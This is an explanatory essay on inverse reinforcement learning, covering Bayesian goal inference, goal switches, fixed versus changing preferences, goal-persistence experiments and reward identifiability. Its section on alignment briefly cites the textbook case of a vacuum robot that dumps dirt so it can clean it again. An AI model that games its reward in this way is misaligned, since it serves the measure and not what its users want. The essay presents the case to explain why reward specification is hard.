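# Inferring human preferences and values from behaviour, and what goes wrong when people change goals mid-task

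## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from a record of their behaviour. Economists, control engineers, psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on versions of it, and people solve an everyday version whenever they watch somebody act and guess why. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards the same place she was heading for all along, or she may have changed her mind about where to go. She may also have finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and now be rushing to the next thing.

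Her movements are the same under all three explanations, but it matters which one is true to anyone who wants to help her. A friend who drives ahead to meet her at her original destination helps her if she is only being erratic, but leaves her stranded if she has changed her mind.

### From wants to actions

Inferring what a person wants from their actions requires a model of how wants lead to actions. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines by five components. A corridor with a café at the left end, a railway station at the right end and a person standing in the middle is enough to illustrate them.

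A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the person's position. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, here step left or step right. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. In the corridor, a step right always moves the person one place right, but on ice it might not. A *reward function* R gives a numerical score to states or actions, and represents what the person wants. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in three steps counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3.

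A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that a person following it would collect on average:

V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions a person took in them. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for the policy with the highest value.

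In this scheme, a goal is a simple reward function. Baker and colleagues assign a small negative reward to every move until the person reaches the goal and zero reward afterwards, so the best plan is the shortest path. Inferring whether somebody is going to the station or the café is then IRL with only two candidate reward functions.

One more piece is necessary. A perfectly rational person would never take a step in the wrong direction, so a single misstep would rule out a goal for good. Real people dawdle and slip. Most models therefore treat the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that better actions are more likely than worse ones but not certain:

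P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, and the sum is over every action a′ available to the person. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best one.

The randomness in the formula can represent human error, but it can also represent what the observer doesn't know. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists derived the same choice probabilities from models in which the person always picks the best action. The choices look random in these models only because the observer sees less of the situation than the person does. A step away from the station could therefore be a slip, or the person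 could have a good reason that the observer missed, and the formula would give the same probabilities either way. A helper would want to correct the step only if it was a slip.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule turns the model round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that a person has a particular goal, given their actions, is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would act that way, multiplied by the *prior*, which is the probability of the goal before we observe any actions.

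Suppose each step in the corridor costs 1 and there is no discounting. From d steps away, the total cost is d if the person steps towards the goal and d + 2 if they step away, because they must then walk back. The Boltzmann formula depends only on this difference of 2, so the probability of a step towards the goal is e^β/(e^β + e^-β). When β = 1, this is about 0.88, and the probability of a step away is about 0.12.

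Suppose the station and the café are equally likely destinations at the start, and the person steps right. Someone bound for the station does this with probability 0.88 and someone bound for the café with probability 0.12, so the probability that the person is going to the station rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step right raises it to 0.98 and a third to 0.998. It rises this quickly because each step right multiplies the odds in favour of the station by e^(2β), about 7.4 when β = 1.

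That confidence depends on the assumptions as well as the steps. The table gives the belief that the person is going to the station under the original assumptions, for a much less reliable walker, and for a person who was nine times more likely to be going to the café.

| Steps right | β = 1, even prior | β = 0.1, even prior | β = 1, café favoured 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
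| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Observations quickly correct a wrong prior here, but not a wrong β. An observer who mistakes a near-random walker for a reliable one will be almost certain of the walker's goal after three steps, even though those steps carry hardly any information about it.

The observer can use the same method to predict the next action, by working out how likely it is under each goal and weighting each probability by the current belief in that goal. After two steps right, with β = 1 and an even prior, the chance of a third step right is about 0.87. Baker and colleagues compared such calculations with the guesses of people watching animated figures in mazes, and found a close match.

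We can multiply the probabilities of successive steps only if the person follows the same policy at every step. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) explicitly assumes that the person's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what the person has done and seen so far. Someone who gives up on the station halfway and heads for the café violates this assumption.

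### Where the method came from

The oldest version of this idea comes from economics. If a shopper chose one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, an economist who knows the prices and the purchases can infer that the shopper valued the chosen basket at least as much. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function) explains a finite set of purchases exactly when such comparisons never form a contradictory cycle. Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that this "revealed preference" approach first checks whether the person is maximising anything, whereas classical IRL assumes they are.

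Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964 introduced control engineers to a related problem, inverse optimal control: given a rule for steering a system, find the objective for which that rule is best. Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to machine learning in 1998, partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, they had to add a rule of thumb for choosing one.

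According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argues for inferring a reward function rather than copying behaviour directly because a reward function is more likely than a policy to remain useful when the world changes. If builders block the right-hand side of the corridor, the copied rule "step right" is useless, but knowing that the person wants to reach the station still helps to find another way there.

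Two later papers make IRL probabilistic in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir place an explicit prior on reward functions, apply the Boltzmann formula to each action, and compute a probability for every candidate reward function. The prior expresses background knowledge. For a task with a destination, they suggest a prior in which most states have low reward and a few have high reward.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential to whole paths instead, so that the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total reward. They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy. They consider all distributions over paths whose average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, match the observed behaviour, and choose the one that adds no other assumptions. This gives a single best-fitting set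 of reward weights. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a kind of prior still enters indirectly, through the assumption that all paths are equally likely to begin with.

The two forms can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a road before forking. The maximum-entropy form gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action form splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each, only because of where the fork lies.

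In practice the two forms can perform similarly. Ziebart and colleagues trained both on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and compared the predicted routes with held-out trips. The maximum-entropy predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the real routes, and the action-by-action predictions shared 77.3%. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, so learning the drivers' preferences improved the predictions more than the choice between the two forms did. Rawat and Rust describe a later, much larger application, in which Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference model to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

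### Why alignment researchers took it up

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, but writing down what people want by hand is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seems to avoid this problem, because the robot could learn the objective by watching people.

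They see two flaws in that simple plan. The first is that a robot that watches somebody drink coffee in the morning will learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of getting the person what they want.

The other, deeper flaw is that standard IRL assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them, when people who know they are teaching have good reason to act differently. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. If the person considers only the value of their own two items, they make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of the person's tastes learns only that paperclips are worth more, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person had instead made one of each, they would have given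 up 0.02, but a robot that took this to mean they valued the two almost equally would have made 50 of each, worth 50. So a person may teach better by performing slightly worse, and an observer who treats the demonstration as ordinary behaviour will misread it.

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two extremes in how much a system might try to learn about what a person wants. *Ambitious value learning* tries to recover everything the person values, including their preferences about the very long term, well enough that the system could keep acting on those values if the person died tomorrow. The system might pursue different plans from the person's own if those served the person's values better. *Narrow value learning* tries to recover what the person wants in one task, such as an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody,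 or a fix for one software bug that introduces no new ones.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard, and doubts that people have any unified notion of what they want on many of the questions it would have to answer. The worry about the narrow version is that it will not be enough, since capable machines will eventually make plans that no person would have thought of. Christiano replies that people's narrow wants include staying in control of the AI systems they use and better understanding what they themselves want. A system that learned those two wants could be very useful without first settling questions such as how many people there ought to be.

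Most IRL research is narrow in this sense. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), observes that much of it aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance, whereas ambitious value learning aims to do better for people than they could do for themselves. In the discussion below the essay, Shah adds that this requires a good model of the mistakes people make. Suppose the person in the corridor strolls to the café while the last train of the day is about to leave. A narrow learner can hold the café door open, but an ambitious one has to judge whether going to the café was a mistake, which it can't do by counting steps.

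## Goals, preferences and values, and what counts as a change of goal

A reward function can represent where somebody is walking at the moment, what they generally like, or what matters to them most. These last for different amounts of time, and an observer learns about them at very different rates. For example, a woman might be walking to the railway station on a Saturday to visit her sister.

Her *goal* is the outcome she is pursuing now, to see her sister that afternoon. A *subgoal* is an outcome she pursues only because it helps her reach the goal, such as getting to the station. Her *preference* is a standing ranking of outcomes. She ranks a visit above an afternoon in the café, and this ranking helps determine which goals she adopts. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish general preferences, which apply across situations, from goals, which people form anew for each situation. Her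 *value* is what she cares about for its own sake, or would endorse on reflection. This might be her sister's company or doing her duty by her family.

An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of a plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday. The plan raises the question of how to get to the airport, and it also rules out some answers. The afternoon limousine clashes with a meeting with an old friend, which leaves a taxi or a bus. Planning in stages like this would be hopeless if he kept reconsidering whether to fly at all, so Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention, one that desires lack. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds that a person may have conflicting desires but not conflicting intentions.

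This resistance makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do. Suppose someone chooses the theatre over a piano concert, then finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to go in anyway, even if they would have chosen the concert on reconsidering, because reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans. Someone watching them buy the ticket learns what they had decided, but not necessarily what they would choose if they reconsidered.

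The woman's walk is much stronger evidence about some of these things than others. Three steps towards the station make an observer almost certain of where she is heading, as with the reliable walker in the corridor. Suppose that someone who prefers the visit heads for the station on 60% of Saturdays, and someone who prefers the café does so on 30%. The same three steps then raise the probability that she prefers the visit from 0.5 to only 0.67. More steps that day can't raise it further, because even certainty about her destination would only double the odds. If loving sisters and dutiful sisters set out equally often, the observer learns nothing about which she is.

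An observer can't easily infer a walker's intention while her walk goes smoothly, because someone who set off on a whim may walk just as steadily as someone with a plan. The observer learns more if a friend waves to her from a café and she keeps going.

### Goal switches and their look-alikes

A *goal switch* happens when a person replaces one goal with another before reaching the first. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises their idea, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it can't. A goal switch meets neither condition, because the person drops a goal that they haven't reached but still believe they could.

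Suppose an onlooker sees the woman turn round near the station and walk back towards the café. The table lists six possible explanations, including a goal switch, and a later action that would help to identify each.

| Explanation | Why she turned | What she does later |
|---|---|---|
| Goal switch | She decided she would rather have lunch | Stays for lunch, and takes the train as usual next Saturday |
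| Slip | She was on the phone and turned the way she goes to work | Notices, and turns back to the station |
| Completed subgoal | She only came this way to draw cash for lunch | Gives her name for a table she had booked |
| New information about the means | A sign sent her to an entrance behind the café | Walks past the café and into the station |
| Failed plan | Her phone told her that the trains had stopped | Asks about buses, or goes back when the trains restart |
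| Changed preferences | She has come to like quiet Saturdays better than visits | Goes straight to the café on later Saturdays too |

A change in preferences can cause a goal switch, as in the last row, but people can also switch goals while their preferences stay the same. For example, the woman who fancied lunch once may continue to rank visits above lunches.

New information can also cause a real change of goal. In another of Bratman's cases, someone on the way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. If they go to hear the quartet instead, they have changed their goal, though they may have liked quartets all along. The sign at the station, by contrast, affects only how the woman gets to her train.

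None of these later actions is conclusive. A woman who decides on lunch, changes her mind after ten steps and turns back makes the same movements as one who slipped. An observer can favour the slip only by assuming that people seldom change their minds twice in ten steps. A failed plan can also become a switch, if the trains restart while she is reading the menu and she decides to stay. The evidence may also come too late. A friend driving to meet her has to choose a direction when she turns round, and can't wait until next Saturday to find out whether her preferences have changed.

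### One fixed reward function over a larger state

We can describe the woman's change of direction without saying that what she wants has changed. Suppose she turned because she got hungry. Reaching the station is worth 20 to her, and reaching the café is worth 10 when she is full and 30 when she is hungry. She starts five steps from each, each step subtracts 1 from her total, and her trip ends when she reaches either one.

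At the start she is full, so the station is worth 20 − 5 = 15 and the café is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She walks towards the station. Two steps later she is unexpectedly hungry. The station is now worth 20 − 3 = 17, but the café is worth 30 − 7 = 23, so she turns round.

A single fixed reward function can explain why she reliably walks right from this spot on days when she is full and left on days when she is hungry if the state includes both her position and her hunger, but not if it includes only her position. With both included, her policy is stationary, as Bayesian IRL assumes. So whether her wants count as having changed depends on what the observer includes in the state. In the everyday sense, her goal has still changed, because she was pursuing one outcome and is now pursuing another.

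The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) make a much more ambitious version of this argument in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They read the Latin proverb in their title to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones such as the cost of a person's time.

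One of their examples is a person who wants more good music the more of it they hear. The usual explanation is that the person's taste for music grows. Stigler and Becker assume instead that what the person wants is music appreciation, M, which they produce from listening time t and accumulated skill S:

M = f(t, S)

In Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", past listening builds a person's capacity to appreciate music. An hour of music then yields more appreciation than it used to, so the person consumes more of it with the same tastes. Past heroin use reduces the euphoria each dose produces, so a person may take more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it. The paper also treats advertising as changing what buyers believe they get from a product, without changing their tastes.

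Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove this thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. It does have testable consequences. In their model, a tax reduces addicts' consumption only slightly if the addiction is harmful in their sense, but a good deal if it is beneficial, such as an addiction to music.

Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change. Other models differ in what they allow to change. Philosophers call the view that fixed tastes can explain all behaviour "Becker's thesis". *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* starts from a model in which only a person's information changes. A less restrictive model also lets their prior beliefs change, while their fundamental desires stay fixed.

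The larger state is an improvement when the observer can measure what is in it. For example, time since the last meal is a fair guide to hunger, and records of past listening are a fair guide to musical skill. But if nothing measurable has changed, a defender of fixed tastes can always suppose that something unmeasured did. The description then fits whatever the person does and no longer helps to predict it.

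Another test is whether the woman plans for her hunger. If she has a fixed reward function over position and hunger, and knows that she tends to get hungry, she would eat before leaving or pack a sandwich. Stigler and Becker accept the equivalent for heroin, that some people may never use it because they foresee the addiction. If hunger surprises the woman every Saturday, the observer can keep her reward function fixed only by assuming that she fails to foresee it, and this extra assumption about how she plans could be wrong.

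Hidden states are harder to handle. Suppose the woman gets hungry on 30% of her trips and the observer can't tell which. She then walks towards the station 70% of the time from the spot where she sometimes turns. An observer who assumes that she always wants the station would fit β = 0.42 to those choices and conclude that she chooses rather unreliably, even though she makes the best choice every time.

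There is empirical evidence for such states. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (2021), Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues modelled how people decide whether a reward is worth the effort. They found two hidden states of fatigue that fluctuate from moment to moment on different timescales, and both make people less willing to work.

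A change of mind is even harder to handle, because it may show only in the woman's behaviour. The observer can add a variable g to the state for her current goal and write a fixed reward function R(position, g), but still has to infer g from her steps and notice when it changes.

Even with a perfect measurement, a helper wouldn't know what to do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let a person's evaluations depend on a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. They point out that including θ in the model's state doesn't determine which θ should be used to evaluate the outcome. If a friend buys the woman a non-refundable train ticket just before she gets hungry, she may be grateful when full and annoyed when hungry, and including θ in the state doesn't determine which reaction the friend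 should have acted on.

### How persistently people stick to goals

An observer who allows for goal switches must assume a rate for them, and some later models use a fixed probability of switching at each step. Experiments suggest that people keep a goal longer than its rewards justify.

Cheng and colleagues asked 50 students to steer a figure across a grid to either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that random drift would occasionally knock the figure off course. In the last round, the experimenters controlled the drift. As soon as a player's move revealed which restaurant they had chosen, the game pushed the figure towards the other one, which was then two steps closer. Even so, 35 of the 50 students went on to their original restaurant. None of 50 simulated players did so when they were designed only to maximise reward and could collect it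 at either restaurant.

This supports modelling a short trip as the pursuit of one goal, even when the person would be happy with either of two. But persisting took the students only two extra steps, so we can't tell from this experiment how many more they would have taken before switching goals.

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied how readily people abandon a partly completed goal. Thirty people filled fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. A net could hold only one kind of catch and paid out only when full, so changing to another kind meant losing everything in the net. The amounts on offer drifted and sometimes jumped, so it was often worth starting again. People were more reluctant to give up their catch than a model that approximated the best strategy by simulating future offers, and the gap grew as the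 net filled.

Players might give up a catch because its supply collapsed or because another kind became plentiful. Holton and colleagues call these frustration and temptation. Both influenced players less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation faded faster. Players' reluctance to switch also hurt their performance. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, were less committed to their catch and did better at the game.

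People might have persisted only because they hated to lose what was in the net. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, removed that loss. Their players collected sets of seven tokens and could switch freely between sets without losing any tokens. Every 30 rounds, a different set became the easiest to collect. Players still favoured the set they had made the most progress on more often than a forward-looking strategy would, and tended to return to it after leaving.

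Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a quantity they call momentum, which is the progress made so far multiplied by the current rate of progress. A set with five of its seven tokens and a 20% chance of gaining another in each round has a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2, or 0.14. A set with one of its seven tokens and an 80% chance has a momentum of 1/7 × 0.8, or 0.11. On average, the first set would take ten more rounds to finish and the second would take seven and a half, so a player who follows momentum picks the slower one.

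These results suggest that a constant switch probability is a rough approximation, because people are less likely to leave a goal as they get closer to it and tend to return to a goal they have left. The results also make persistence weaker evidence of preference. A player who keeps filling a net with crab after the crab has run low is pursuing crab, but perhaps only because the net is nearly full.

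Human habits are also a poor guide to how language models behave. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) ran the fishing game on five models, most of them released in 2025. They measured how much better switching had to be before a player became as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player scores 0, and people averaged 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly close to people at 2.5, though it may have seen the published human data in training. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, scored −1.7, so it switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched so rarely that Molinaro and colleagues could not calculate a score. It never abandoned a catch in 30 of its 40 runs, and did so only once in each of the other ten.

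## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

An observer may be unable to tell what a person wants, even if the person's goal never changes and the observer watches indefinitely. Suppose the woman on her way to the station has one fixed goal, and the observer knows her *planner*, the process that turns her reward function into a policy, including how reliably she picks good actions. After enough trips, the observer knows her whole policy, which is how often she takes each action in each state.

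A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data, together with the observer's assumptions, determine it. The woman's reward function is not identifiable, because several different reward functions lead to exactly the same policy, and watching her for longer in the same place can't show which one is hers.

### From the all-zero reward to potential shaping

The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere. It makes every action equally good, so it explains anything a woman does if the observer assumes only that she always takes a best action. If the observer assumes instead that she is Boltzmann-rational, her behaviour can rule it out. She would step left and right equally often if she had nothing to gain, so if she steps towards the station 88% of the time, she must want something.

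Adding the same constant to every reward usually makes no difference either, since she collects it whatever she does. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, notes that this holds only if her choices can't change how long the episode lasts. In the corridor, each step has a reward of −1 and the walk ends when she arrives. If we add 2 to each step's reward, it becomes 1, and she would do best to keep walking forever without arriving.

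Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. The scale does affect a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour, but only through β times the reward, so doubling her rewards and halving β changes nothing. An observer can therefore recover the scale if β is known, but not otherwise.

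Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious ambiguity in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the new state s′, minus the potential of the old state s:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. Suppose the woman walks from home to a bridge in one step and from the bridge to the station in another, with γ = 0.9. The original reward function gives her 10 for reaching the station and nothing otherwise. The shaped one uses a potential of 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere.

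| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Bridge to station | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Bridge to home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The walk to the station is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped rewards. A trip to the bridge and back is worth 0 under both. The totals match even though the shaped rewards seem to describe a different woman, who enjoys reaching the bridge and hates turning back.

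This works for any potential, because whatever shaping adds at one step it takes away at the next:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The remainder depends only on where she starts, so all her options from there gain or lose the same amount. The best action stays the best, and the Boltzmann probabilities don't change because they depend only on the differences between her options.

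### Any value function gives a reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. They assume an *entropy-regularised* person, who maximises her reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices. Entropy measures how evenly she spreads her choices over the available actions. Her policy has the Boltzmann form, with λ in place of 1/β, except that she expects her later choices to be noisy too and takes this into account. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections, because she might miss a connection.

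The theorem starts from any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function f then makes π her best policy and v her value function, meaning that v(s) is the total, including the entropy bonus, that she can expect from state s:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, and the sum is over every possible next state. The formula follows from two facts about an entropy-regularised person:

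Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ)

In the first equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The second is the Boltzmann formula, with v(s) replacing the denominator as the term that normalises the probabilities. Taking logarithms in the second gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s), and substituting the first for Q gives the theorem's formula. So every reward function that explains the policy has this form.

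We also need to check that every v works. If we choose any v and define f by the formula, then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). In this model, the value of a state is λ log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over her actions. This equals v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which is v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. When γ is below 1, only one value function satisfies these equations, so it must be the v we chose.

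Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A corridor with 11 squares and two actions has 22 unknown rewards. The two action probabilities on each square add up to 1, so the observer learns only 11 independent numbers. That leaves 11 numbers undetermined, which are the values of v, one for each square.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out. With λ = 1, a walker who steps right with probability 0.88 gets −0.13 for each step right and −2.12 for each step left. This reward explains her behaviour as a preference for stepping right, not as an attempt to reach a destination. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly treat people as short-sighted in this way.

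Subtracting a potential Φ from v adds the shaping term, averaged over the possible next states, to f. Potential shaping therefore accounts for all the ambiguity that remains when the observer knows λ and the environment stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, such as positions and speeds. Economists use models in which people always choose the best action for reasons that are partly hidden. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the standard version of these models produces the same policies, so the theorem covers them too.

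### When the ambiguity matters

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh call ambiguity *representational* when the reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every environment. They study rewards that depend only on the state a person reaches, and prove that two such functions are equivalent only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so a helper can use either. Amin and Singh also count the all-zero reward as a representational problem, because it fits any optimal behaviour in any environment. A learner has to rule it out by assuming that the person prefers some states to others.

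*Experimental* ambiguity is more dangerous, because the reward functions predict the same behaviour in the environments the observer has seen but not in others. In Amin and Singh's example, a simulated agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square, x, and stays there. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less, and pass through y only when that doesn't lengthen the journey. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y. A helper who had concluded that the agent valued only x would have sent it to x instead.

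Whether potential shaping does harm depends on what the reward is used for. Suppose the woman could also reach the station by a longer, five-step route. That route is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, under both reward functions in the table, so she usually takes the bridge, which is worth 9. Then builders put up a barrier, so setting off along the bridge road now leaves her at home.

A helper with the original reward function sends her the long way round. A helper with the shaped one has to know whether the 4.5 was for arriving on the bridge or for setting off along the bridge road. If it was for arriving, she can no longer earn it, and the long way round is still best. If it was for setting off, she can earn it at every step by walking into the barrier forever, which is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. The observer can't tell which, because until now she arrived every time she set off.

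Ng, Harada and Russell proved that in the first case, where the added reward depends on the state she actually reaches, shaping doesn't change the best policies, whatever happens to the roads, as long as γ stays the same. They also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged unless we know more about the environment.

Economists face this problem whenever they predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that past purchases give no direct evidence of how people would respond to a lower one. Economists inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Different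 sets of preferences could fit the old purchases equally well but imply different responses to the new taxes, so the forecast depends partly on the assumptions used to choose between them.

### What optimal and noisy behaviour leave undetermined

People who make occasional mistakes can reveal more about what they want than people who never do. Someone who always chooses the best drink, and whose favourite is tea, will order tea every time, so a waiter won't know whether to offer coffee or water when the tea runs out. Another customer orders tea 80% of the time, coffee 15% and water 5%. If her choices are entropy-regularised with λ = 1, coffee is worth log(0.15/0.05), or about 1.1, more to her than water. This calculation works only if her mistakes follow the assumed formula.

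*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) presents a general way to make such comparisons, which Skalse and Abate extend. The method groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a particular use if, within each group, every reward function gives the same answer. From optimal behaviour alone, the waiter can therefore do the first task, bringing the best drink, but can't rank the other drinks.

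| Assumed behaviour | Reward functions that fit equally well | Best policies in the same environment | Ranking of all policies in the same environment | Best policies in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | All those with the same best actions in every state | Determined | Usually not determined | Not guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by shaping, or only in ways that keep the average reward for each action the same | Determined | Determined | Not guaranteed |
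| Entropy-regularised | As for Boltzmann-rational | Determined | Determined | Not guaranteed |

The first row assumes that when several actions tie for best, the person sometimes takes each of them. Otherwise the observer may mistake one that the person never takes for an inferior action.

Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how badly a helper could do by following one when the other is correct. They show that after any change in the environment's dynamics, however small, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well are the maximum distance of 1 apart. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next.

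Suppose a step on ice succeeds 90% of the time and ends in a slip otherwise. If we add 100 to the reward for succeeding and subtract 900 from the reward for slipping, the average change is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so the woman's behaviour on this ice stays the same. But if the chance of slipping rises to 11%, the average change becomes 0.89 × 100 − 0.11 × 900 = −10, and a helper using the altered rewards might conclude that she should never cross. With larger adjustments to the rewards, an even smaller change in the ice would have the same effect.

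This is a worst case. Few people would believe that the woman cares so much about each step, and a sensible prior, like those Ramachandran and Amir use, would make such rewards very improbable. But the observer would have to rely on that prior to dismiss them, because her behaviour on the old ice gives no evidence against them.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

Observing someone in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Watching the woman for one day with the barrier in place would show that she takes the long way round, so she doesn't value setting off along the bridge road for its own sake.

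Cao and colleagues work out when two environments are enough. Suppose the observer sees her policy under two different transition functions, T₁ and T₂, or two different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. If her reward function is the same in both, their formula must give the same f each time. Setting the two versions equal gives

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) − λ log π₁(a | s)

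The observer knows every term on the right. The left has two unknown numbers for each state, and each action in each state gives one equation. If the effects of her actions vary enough, these equations determine her reward function up to an added constant.

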